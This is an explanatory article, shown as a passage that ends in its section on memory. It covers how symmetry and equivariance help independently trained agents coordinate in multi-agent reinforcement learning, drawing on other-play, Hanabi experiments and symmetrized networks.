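# Symmetry as an inductive bias for coordination in multi-agent learning

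## What are symmetries and symmetric policies in a team of agents?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, every agent receives the same reward, so the agents have no conflict of interest. They still have to coordinate, because the best action for one depends on what the others do. Many tasks have several equally good solutions that differ only in an arbitrary choice. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right. Agents that learn together usually settle on one such solution. Agents from another training run may settle on a different one, and then the two groups do badly when they have to work together.

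One response is to build the equivalence into the learner, so that it treats situations, actions or agents alike whenever the task gives no reason to distinguish them. This is an example of an *inductive bias*, meaning anything that, before any data come in, restricts what a learner can learn or influences what it tends to learn. A hard bias is part of the architecture. For example, a neural network can be wired so that it treats a scene and its mirror image consistently whatever its weights are. A soft bias is part of the training procedure. *PRISM* (2026), a method for training robots on several objectives at once, uses a soft bias. For a legged robot, flexing a leg is essentially the mirror image of extending it. An ordinary policy has to learn the two motions separately, while a policy that respects the symmetry can reuse experience of one for the other. PRISM adds a penalty to the training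 objective for departures from this symmetry.

### Teams, self-play and cross-play

The usual model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: several agents, each seeing only part of the state, act separately for one shared reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, write it as a tuple, which in lightly simplified notation is

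$$(S,\; n,\; \{A^i\},\; \{O^i\},\; P,\; R,\; \{U^i\},\; T,\; \gamma,\; b_0).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $n$ the number of agents. Agent $i$ has a set of actions $A^i$ and a set of observations $O^i$. An episode lasts $T$ steps, and the distribution $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. At every step agent $i$ sees $o^i = U^i(s)$ and picks an action. The joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and earns the team a shared reward $R(s', s, a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

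A single observation may not reveal enough, so each agent acts on its whole history $\tau^i$ of observations and actions. Its local policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history. The joint policy $\pi$ is the collection of these local policies, and its probabilities multiply:

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

Because the joint policy is a product of separate policies, each agent can randomise its own actions, but the agents cannot coordinate through a shared random signal. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, explicitly exclude such signals because they would permit joint behaviour that no product of separate policies can produce.

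Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of rewards. In *self-play* (SP), agents train or take their test with the partners they learned with, and $J(\pi)$ is their score. In *cross-play* (XP), the experimenter seats agents from independent training runs together. For two runs, A and B, that produced the joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, the cross-play score averages over the two ways of seating them:

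$$J_{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \frac{J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)}{2},$$

where the subscript names the run and the superscript the seat.

Cross-play is the standard measure for *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well at the first meeting with a partner who trained independently for the same purpose. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents this as a problem for designers, such as several firms whose self-driving cars will meet every day in novel traffic. The firms can agree on a learning rule but cannot coordinate the policies it produces. The older problem of ad-hoc teamwork is harder to define. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that an ad-hoc agent has to fit in with whatever teammates it gets, including ones whose habits make them bad at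 working with anyone new, whereas in zero-shot coordination both sides have prepared for the meeting.

A small game from Forkel and colleagues shows why a good self-play score can mislead. Two players each pick one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
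| **Play 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play has two best solutions. Both players can always choose action 1, or both can always choose action 2, and either convention earns 2, the highest payoff in the table. But pairing players from runs that settled on different conventions earns −2. In a large population where half the runs settled on each convention, half of random pairs share a convention and the rest don't, so the average cross-play score is 0.

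### From symmetric tasks to symmetric policies

Mathematicians describe symmetry with *groups*. A group of transformations is a set that includes doing nothing, the result of doing any two of its transformations in a row, and an inverse that undoes each one. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) uses rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees as its example. Turning by 90 degrees and then by 180 is the same as turning by 270, and a further turn of 90 degrees undoes that rotation.

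A *symmetry of a task* is a relabelling that leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. Formally it is a set of one-to-one maps, all written $\phi$ for short, that rename the states, the actions and the observations, and that satisfy four conditions for all states and joint actions:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s', s, a)$$

$$U(\phi(s)) = \phi(U(s))$$

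$$b_0(\phi(s)) = b_0(s)$$

In other words, renamed actions in a renamed state lead to the renamed next state with the same probability as before, and they earn the same reward. The agents' observations in a renamed state are the renamed versions of their original observations. Renamed starting states are as likely as the originals. (Wang and Lawry keep this last condition separate because it affects only returns averaged over starting states.) In the three-action game, exchanging the names of actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves the table unchanged, but exchanging 1 and 3 changes it because (1, 1) gives a reward of 2 and (3, 3) gives a reward of 1. The group of relabellings for this game therefore has two members, the exchange of 1 and 2 and the relabelling that does nothing.

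A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The relabelled policy is

$$\phi(\pi^i)(a^i \mid \tau^i) = \pi^i(\phi^{-1}(a^i) \mid \phi^{-1}(\tau^i)).$$

The relabelled policy translates the history back into the old labels, applies the old policy, and translates the resulting action into the new labels. Relabelling every agent in the same way leaves the return unchanged, so $J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, but relabelling only one agent can sharply reduce it. In the three-action game, $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$ falls from 2 to −2 when $\phi$ exchanges actions 1 and 2. This is why an agent can have trouble coordinating with a stranger, since even one who learned an equally good solution may behave like the agent's training partner under a relabelling the agent doesn't know.

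A policy is *equivariant* when $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every symmetry $\phi$ in the group, or equivalently when

$$\pi^i(\phi(a^i) \mid \phi(\tau^i)) = \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

A policy is *equivariant* if relabelling what the agent sees relabels its actions in the matching way. *Invariance* is the special case in which the action does not change. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that sees some coloured circles. An invariant policy responds to the number of circles and ignores their colour. An equivariant policy may respond to colour, but if the agent points to the red button when it sees red circles, it must point to the blue button when it sees the same number of blue ones.

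Wang and Lawry distinguish equivariance, which is a property of a single policy, from the symmetry of the task, which constrains how the returns of all policies relate to one another. A symmetric task can have many asymmetric policies. In the three-action game, for example, both self-play optima are asymmetric, because exchanging actions 1 and 2 turns each optimum into the other.

In that game, an equivariant player must give actions 1 and 2 the same probability, $p$ for the first player and $q$ for the second. With probability $2p \times 2q$, neither player takes action 3, and the payoffs of 2 and −2 are then equally likely and average to 0. In every other case the payoff is 1, so the expected return is $1 - 4pq$. Its maximum is 1, which a pair reaches by always playing action 3. Action 3 yields 1 with any partner, so the pair also gets 1 in cross-play. The symmetry constraint therefore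 halves the team's self-play return but raises its cross-play return from 0 to 1.

That comparison assumes an even split between the two conventions. If a fraction $f$ of all runs settled on action 1 and the rest on action 2, the average cross-play score of the convention-followers would be $2(2f-1)^2$, which exceeds 1 only when more than about 85% of runs settle on the same action. The arbitrary convention would therefore be the better choice if learners leaned strongly enough toward the same action, but nothing in the game favors either one.

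Equivariance alone does not make a policy good. Choosing uniformly at random is also equivariant, as Muglich and colleagues point out, but it earns only 5/9 in the three-action game. Some tasks have no counterpart to action 3. In the game studied in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two players must pick the same card out of five interchangeable ones. Other-play is a form of self-play in which each agent sees the task under its own random relabelling. It stops agents from adopting a rule such as "always pick green", but does not determine which card they should pick instead.

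### Three kinds of symmetry

The literature uses the word for several things, and the purposes behind them differ.

A *relabelling symmetry* renames actions or observations but leaves every agent in its place, for example by swapping actions 1 and 2 or two card colours. Hu and colleagues define symmetry this way. Enforcing it is meant to make agents compatible with partners they have not trained with, since policies from separate training runs cannot conflict over arbitrary labels that neither uses.

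An *agent-swap symmetry* exchanges agents. Treutlein and colleagues allow this by adding a map between agents to the definition, so that one agent's actions and observations translate into another's. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) group players into *orbits*: two players belong to the same orbit if a sequence of permitted swaps takes one to the other. A joint policy is symmetric in this sense exactly when all players in an orbit use the same strategy. The practical aim is to find one policy for the whole team, as designers do with parameter sharing, where all agents have the same network and weights. Agents with a common reward are not necessarily interchangeable. In Wang and Lawry's example, both agents receive the reward $r(a_1, a_2) = a_1$, but only the first agent's action affects it.

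A *geometric symmetry* is a symmetry of physical space, such as a rotation or a reflection. Van der Pol and colleagues consider a grid of traffic lights, each controlled by its own agent. Rotating the whole town 90 degrees clockwise moves the lower-left crossing to the upper left and turns its local view of the traffic, so the rotation both exchanges agents and relabels their observations. Turning each crossing in place is not a symmetry of the task, because the streets no longer join up. Van der Pol and colleagues use symmetry to learn from less data, and they contrast this aim with Hu and colleagues' aim of coordination. A learner that treats rotated copies of a situation as unrelated inputs may have to learn the same behaviour several times. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the reduction in data. It shows that the agent can learn on a smaller problem,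 in which equivalent situations count as one, and still obtain a policy that is optimal for the original.

The kind of symmetry does not always indicate its purpose. Hu and colleagues explain their definition with a robot in a square room with its goal in the middle, where flipping the room upside down swaps "up" and "down". Benintendi and colleagues also use reflections of a grid to prepare foraging agents for unfamiliar partners.

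How much reward the symmetry constraint gives up depends on its purpose. When one central controller sees everything and chooses all the actions, a symmetric task always has a symmetric optimal policy, so requiring symmetry doesn't lower the best achievable reward. In the three-action game, such a controller could toss one coin to send both players to action 1 or both to action 2, which favours neither label and earns 2 every time. Separate agents have no shared coin, so under the same constraint they can expect at most 1.

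### Clashing conventions and divided roles

"Breaking symmetry" can refer to a fault or a skill. The fault is *incompatible symmetry breaking*, in which independent runs settle on different options among equivalent ones. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid a collision by swerving left or right. In each run, the robots learn one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

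*Role differentiation* is the skill of taking different actions from teammates when the task requires it. Emmons and colleagues imagine two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both drive to the same place. If both taxis follow the same rule and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do is toss separate coins, for an average payoff of 1.5. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) cites Angluin's 1980 proof that no deterministic procedure can break symmetry in a network of anonymous machines. In practice, agents often see different things, so they can act differently even under a shared policy. For example, the taxi nearer the office drives to the office.

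Both can occur in the same task. Suppose one training run always sends the first taxi home and the second to work, and another run does the reverse. Each team has divided the labour correctly, but if we pair the first taxi from the first run with the second taxi from the other, both drive home. Forbidding all asymmetry would prevent this clash, but it would also prevent the division of labour that the passengers need. The three-action game is simpler in this respect, because both players choose the same action in its self-play optima. These optima break the symmetry between actions but preserve the symmetry between agents.

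### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most experiments on coordination with strangers use two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a research benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, or 0 if the team loses all its lives.

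Hint tokens in Hanabi are too scarce to identify every card the team needs, so good players rely on conventions to read extra meaning into each other's choices. Any permutation of the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives $5! = 120$ relabelling symmetries. Ranks cannot be permuted, because the stacks must run from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method. The agents scored 23.97 on average with their own partners but only 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

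In Overcooked, cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, then dish it up and serve it for a shared reward of 20. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted the environment from a video game. It is a weaker test of conventions than Hanabi, since *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures between agents not trained together came from situations they had rarely met in training. *OvercookedV2* introduced a new version with hidden information to replace the original.

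## How does training against relabelled partners prevent clashing conventions?

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each agent its own random relabelling of the task during training. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels therefore fails during training, when the agents can still learn a different one, rather than when an agent first plays with an unfamiliar partner.

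### The ten-lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, at the same time and without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. Suppose every lever has a reward of 1. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so each player can only guess. They match one time in ten, for an expected reward of 0.1.

Lowering the payoff of one lever to 0.9 gives the players something to agree on. If both pull that lever, they earn 0.9 every time, whereas if both guess among the nine levers that still pay 1, they match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average.

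Self-play misses this solution because two agents that train together can settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. Hu and colleagues point out that the 0.9 lever is the only one that a method built to maximise the team's own score would never choose. Training against a varied group of self-play agents doesn't help either. Treutlein and colleagues explain that these agents are spread over the nine better levers, so an agent that learns to respond to them also picks one of those nine.

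Hu and colleagues ran both methods on this game with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents reached a reward of 1.0 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs. The other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 with both their training partners and agents from other runs.

### The objective and what it equals

Where self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, other-play for two agents maximises

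$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the group of relabelling symmetries that the designer supplies, and each $\phi$ in it is equally likely. Agent 1 now has to do well with every relabelled version of its partner.

In the lever game, $\Phi$ contains the $9! = 362{,}880$ ways of shuffling the nine equal levers, with the 0.9 lever left in place. A pair that always pulls lever 3, one of the nine, gets a return of 1 in self-play. Other-play relabels the partner's lever 3 as each of the nine with equal probability, so the pair's expected return drops to 1/9. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever gets 0.9 in both. In the three-action game of the previous section, "always play action 1" has an other-play value of 0, the average of 2 and −2, while "always play action 3" keeps its value of 1.

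Those are also the cross-play averages for that game, and Hu and colleagues give a short proof of why the two match. Let $\pi^i_\Phi$ be the policy of a player who draws a relabelling $\phi$ at random from $\Phi$ at the start of the episode and plays $\phi(\pi^i)$ throughout. The other-play value of $\pi$ equals the return when both players do this independently.

The proof combines the earlier identity $J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ with one new fact: composing every member of $\Phi$ with one fixed member $\phi_1$ gives back the whole of $\Phi$, with each member appearing exactly once. This holds because $\Phi$ is a group: the compositions all stay inside it, and the inverse of $\phi_1$ prevents any two of them from coinciding. Then

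$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\; J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\; J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\; J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= J(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition. The second applies a random relabelling $\phi_1$ to both agents, which leaves the value unchanged. For any given $\phi_1$, the composition $\phi_1\phi_2$ is uniformly distributed over $\Phi$, just as $\phi_2$ is, so the third line replaces it with an independent draw. The last line just names the two mixtures.

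Other-play scores a team as if its two players had chosen their labels separately, so agreeing on labels doesn't raise the score. An equivariant policy scores the same under other-play as under self-play, because $\phi(\pi^2) = \pi^2$. The mixture $\pi_\Phi$ is itself equivariant, so the highest possible other-play value is the highest return of any equivariant joint policy. Other-play searches for that policy with an ordinary network, whereas the architectures in the next section make every policy equivariant by construction.

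The trained network can still treat equivalent levers differently. When all ten levers give a reward of 1, "always pull lever 3" and "pull any lever at random" both have an other-play value of 0.1, so training doesn't favour the random policy.

### Should both designers use it?

Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is the right choice for designers who can't consult each other. They treat the choice of training method as a game in which each designer picks a *learning rule*, a procedure that takes a task and returns a policy. A pair of learning rules is a *meta-equilibrium* if neither designer alone could raise the expected payoff by switching rules. They claim that two designers who both use other-play are in a meta-equilibrium, and that no other meta-equilibrium has a higher expected payoff.

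The lever game shows why the second half of the claim matters. If one designer's agent pulls the 0.9 lever, the other's earns nothing unless it does the same, so both choosing that lever is a meta-equilibrium. Both agents guessing among the nine better levers is also a meta-equilibrium, because an agent that switched to the 0.9 lever would never match its partner and would earn nothing. The first equilibrium pays 0.9, while the second pays 1/9 on average.

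The general argument rests on the assumption that the designers share an algorithm but no labels. Without shared labels, a learning rule that can produce $\pi$ is equally likely to produce any relabelled version $\phi(\pi)$. A designer can therefore choose only a uniform mixture $\pi_\Phi$ over these versions, and other-play picks the mixture with the highest return.

Treutlein and colleagues turned this assumption into a formal game. Each designer receives a copy of the task with randomly assigned names for its states, actions and observations, trains a whole team on that copy, and keeps one agent. The kept agents then play the original task together. In this game, the optimality proof also requires the other-play objective to have a single best solution. Some tasks have several best solutions that clash with each other, a problem discussed in a later section.

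How well the argument applies to real tasks depends on whether the options lack shared labels. Hu and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. People can answer it because the places have names and reputations that both friends know. Likewise, if the levers were numbered and both designers expected the other to think of number 1 first, their agents could earn 1 instead of 0.9. Other-play discards such shared associations along with arbitrary ones. This is sensible when designers don't know which associations a partner has, but when they do, it gives up reward that the agents could have earned.

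### How the relabelling works during training

To train with other-play, the designer relabels each agent's observations and actions without changing the learning algorithm or the environment. At the start of every episode, the program draws a separate random relabelling $\phi_i$ for each agent. It translates agent $i$'s observations into that agent's labels, and translates the agent's actions back before the environment carries them out. Agent $i$'s policy therefore acts on the environment as a relabelled policy, as the objective requires.

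In Hanabi, the relabellings permute the five colours. One player might see red cards as blue while the other sees them as green. When the first player hints "blue", the program marks the red cards in the partner's hand, and the partner learns that those cards are "green". The hint still tells the partner which stack the cards belong to, because the partner also sees the red stack on the table as green. But the partner can't recognise a private code in which the first player's fifth colour means "discard your first card", because the partner sees that colour as each of the five equally often.

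Hu and colleagues describe this as a kind of *domain randomisation*. In ordinary domain randomisation, engineers vary irrelevant features of a simulation, such as the camera angle, so that the system learns to ignore them. Here, the agent should learn to ignore how its partner breaks symmetries. The randomisation has to be asymmetric, meaning the agents get different relabellings within the same episode. If both players saw the levers shuffled in the same way, "pull whatever looks like lever 3" would still earn a reward of 1 every time.

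Because the change is made outside the learning algorithm, other-play works with almost any self-play method. An exception is the broader version that Treutlein and colleagues define, in which symmetries may also exchange the agents. Its best policies may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimum, so applying a standard solver to a modified Dec-POMDP is not enough. Treutlein and colleagues instead trained on the objective directly with a policy gradient method, which gradually adjusts the probabilities of actions.

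Training against relabelled partners also extends to agents whose interests differ. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 1,000 agents who guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. Each agent earns rewards for being right and for agreeing with its neighbours. Agents that put weight on agreement could all learn to open with 0 before hearing from anyone, which would be a poor model of how opinions spread. Other-play prevents this by swapping 0 and 1 for a random subset of agents in each episode. The swap applies to their private evidence, their neighbours' guesses and their own guesses, but not to the option to abstain. Each agent still maximises its own return, but agents can now reach agreement only through rounds of signalling.

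Seier and colleagues also keep the relabelling on during evaluation, because they found that unwanted conventions could otherwise return. The lopsided lever policy suggests that this could happen because a leftover preference for 0 can be harmless in training, while the random flips scramble it, but can make all agents agree instantly once the flips stop.

### Hanabi with independently trained AI partners

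The main experiment in 2020 added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi in self-play. Agents must try random moves during training, which makes it harder for their partners to infer information from their actions. To address this, SAD also shows each agent the move its partner considered best, but only during training.

Hu and colleagues compared four methods: SAD with and without other-play, each with and without an auxiliary task (AUX). In the auxiliary task, the network also learns to predict whether each card in its own hand is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained twelve models per method, using four network architectures with three seeds each. They then paired the models within each method and had each pair play 10,000 two-player games.

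| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

In Hanabi, other-play multiplied SAD's cross-play score by six and lowered its self-play score by only 0.04 points. The sacrifice was proportionally larger in the lever game, where other-play earned a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Hanabi evidently has conventions that treat all colours alike and work nearly as well as the arbitrary ones.

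The auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, improved SAD slightly more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Other-play added 4.4 points on top of the auxiliary task, but much of that gain was due to a single bad model. Without the worst model in each group, the difference shrinks to 1.4 points.

SAD with other-play also remained more than 8 points below its self-play score. The smallest networks worked together almost perfectly, while the larger ones diverged more. The choice of symmetries is part of the reason. Permuting the colours can turn one colour hint into another, but it can't turn a colour hint into a rank hint or change the positions of the cards. For the worst partner in this group, a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card". All 120 relabellings preserve that rule, so other-play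 can't remove it. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of the gap comes from a flaw in the objective and not just from imperfect training.

Other attempts to avoid arbitrary conventions either did worse or did well without avoiding them. Hu and colleagues trained a ladder of agents, each of which learned to respond to the one below it, with a random player at the bottom. After ten levels, the best cross-play score was still below 7. They also trained two separate populations of four agents, and agents from different populations scored about 20 together. The two populations used colour hints in different and arbitrary ways, but they still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints.

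All these figures date from 2020. According to Benintendi and colleagues, the best cross-play score in Hanabi by October 2026 came from a form of plain self-play with an unusually strong incentive to keep actions random.

Cross-play between twelve models from one laboratory may be too easy a test, since real designers would each write their own program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this for other-play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game meant as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained 22 versions of the method, with eight seeds each, varying such details as the type of network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded eleven versions that played badly even with their own partners. The rest scored an average of 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between different versions, a difference well within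 the margin of error. This similarity is good evidence that other-play doesn't depend on such details, although all 22 versions were variations on one base algorithm, and teams working from a written description alone might diverge further.

### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. Hu and colleagues chose both bots by cross-play score. The other-play bot was the best SAD + AUX + other-play model, and the self-play bot came from the public release of the earlier SAD work. The self-play bot was a strong baseline, averaging 20.99 with models that differed only in their seed.

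People scored 15.75 on average with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Because some shuffled decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. If the bots were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

The averages depend on an unusual scoring rule. Teams that lost all three lives kept their points, whereas the usual rule gives them 0. Teams lost all three lives in 9 of the 20 games with the other-play bot and in 17 of the 20 with the self-play bot. Under the usual rule, both averages would fall, but the other-play bot would still rank higher. The published totals imply that its average would be at least 4.95, while the self-play bot's would be at most 3.75 because only three of its games would score any points.

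The study also used only one bot for each method, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from the quirks of the two networks. Other-play may not have been the only difference between the bots, because they came from different rounds of training.

A larger study in 2021, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, was less favourable to other-play. Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the other-play bot and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. Experienced players rated the other-play bot especially harshly, and even the three people who reached 24 points with it strongly preferred SmartBot. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu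 and colleagues point to other-play's assumption that the partner has also prepared to play with strangers. Human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards.

More recently, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners that imitate people, using more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website whose players share many conventions. Under the usual scoring rule, an other-play agent averaged 13.91 points with these partners over 1,000 games, compared with 10.16 for a self-play agent. The other-play agent's median was much higher, at 19, which suggests many ordinary games and a sizeable share with very low scores. An agent trained by *off-belief learning* averaged 21.04, also without having seen any human games. This method interprets a partner's past moves as if they came from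 a fixed reference policy, which leaves little room for private codes of any kind.

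## How can a network be made to respect symmetry?

Other-play rewards a network for treating equivalent options alike but does not guarantee that it will. Designers can guarantee this by averaging the network's outputs over a group of relabellings, which makes the outputs equivariant whatever the weights are. Muglich and colleagues developed this idea for Hanabi in 2022 and called it the *equivariant coordinator*. It works with agents trained for the purpose and with agents already trained by another method.

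### The symmetrizer

A *symmetrizer* is an operation that averages a network over a symmetry group. For a network $\psi$ that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, one per action, it is

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_g x).$$

Here $G$ is the group of relabellings and $|G|$ is its size. $L_g$ relabels the input, and $K_g$ relabels the actions in the output. For each relabelling, the program renames what the agent sees, runs the network, and translates the output back into the original names. It then averages the results. In Hanabi, $L_g$ permutes the colours in everything the player observes. $K_g$ permutes the entries for the five colour hints and leaves the entries for rank hints, plays and discards in place.

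van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, introduced the symmetrizer for single linear layers. Researchers had previously derived equivariant layers by hand for each group. With the symmetrizer, a program can draw random weight matrices, average each one over the group, and extract a small set of building blocks from which it can assemble every equivariant layer. Muglich and colleagues average over the whole network instead. They found that layer-by-layer methods didn't scale to Hanabi and usually didn't allow recurrent layers, which give a network its memory.

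The proof of equivariance takes three lines. Let $h$ be any relabelling in $G$, and apply it to the input:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(\psi)(L_h x) &= \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_{gh}\, x) \\
&= \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{m \in G} K_h K_m^{-1}\, \psi(L_m x) \\
&= K_h\, S(\psi)(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, $m$ is the combined relabelling $gh$. Then $g = mh^{-1}$, so $K_g^{-1} = K_h K_m^{-1}$. As in the other-play proof, $m$ takes each value in the group exactly once, so the sum has the same terms and $S(\psi)$ is equivariant.

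The symmetrizer also leaves equivariant networks unchanged. If $\psi(L_g x) = K_g \psi(x)$ for every $g$, each term in the average is $K_g^{-1} K_g \psi(x) = \psi(x)$, so the average is also $\psi(x)$. Symmetrizing a network therefore rules out only functions that break the symmetry.

The proof depends on $G$ being a group, because otherwise $m$ could fall outside the set. Suppose a network always gives red a score of 1, and blue and green 0. Let $r$ be the relabelling that turns red into blue, blue into green and green into red. The set containing only $r$ and the relabelling that changes nothing is not a group, since applying $r$ twice gives a third relabelling. Averaging over just these two gives red and green 1/2 each and blue 0, so the scores are still unequal. Including the third relabelling gives every colour 1/3.

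The same re-indexing shows that two networks differing only by a relabelling in $G$ become identical once symmetrized. Muglich and colleagues included this result in the original version of their paper. Symmetrizing over all 120 permutations of the colours would therefore remove every clash between training runs whose strategies differ only by such a permutation, but separate runs also differ in ways that no permutation of colours can undo.

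### An example with three actions

The three-action game from the first section shows what averaging does to a policy. This is an illustration, not one of the paper's experiments. Suppose an agent has trained with a partner who always plays action 1, and has correctly learned what each action earns with that partner. Its action values are $(2, -2, 1)$. The group contains the swap of actions 1 and 2 and the relabelling that does nothing. The players see nothing before they act, so only the outputs need relabelling:

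$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2, -2, 1) + (-2, 2, 1)\big] = (0, 0, 1).$$

A greedy agent, which picks the action with the highest value, now plays action 3 and earns 1 with any partner. Each action's averaged value equals what it would earn with a partner equally likely to have settled on action 1 or action 2. In a longer game this match is only approximate, because each value also assumes that the agent itself will keep following its old convention.

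Averaging probabilities gives a worse result. The policy "always play action 1" has probabilities $(1, 0, 0)$, and averaging them over the swap gives $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. Two agents that play this way earn 2 half the time and −2 half the time, for an average of 0. Unlike the action values, the probabilities did not include the information that action 3 was a good alternative. The agents in Muglich and colleagues' experiments all choose actions by their estimated values.

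Even action values can lack the necessary information. In the ten-lever game, an agent whose partner always pulls lever 3 assigns that lever a value of 1 and every other lever a value of 0, including the one that gives a reward of 0.9. Averaging over the shuffles of the nine equal levers gives each of them a value of 1/9 and leaves the 0.9 lever at 0. The agent still chooses one of the nine, now with no reason to prefer any of them. An agent trained under the symmetry constraint from the start would learn to pull the 0.9 lever, but symmetrizing an agent after training can't recover a strategy that the agent values less than the alternatives.

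The tie also shows that equivariant values don't guarantee an equivariant choice. If the program breaks ties by taking the first lever in its list, the choice again depends on the arbitrary labels. Choosing at random among tied actions avoids this.

### Memory

Hanabi agents need to remember earlier turns, so they use an LSTM, a recurrent network that passes two lists of numbers from each step to the next, called the hidden state and the cell state. At each step, the equivariant coordinator runs the network on every relabelled observation, using the same previous memory each time. Each relabelling $g$ produces a new hidden state $h_{t,g}$ and cell state $c_{t,g}$, and the coordinator averages them:

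$$h_t = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} h_{t,g}, \qquad c_t = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} c_{t,g}.$$

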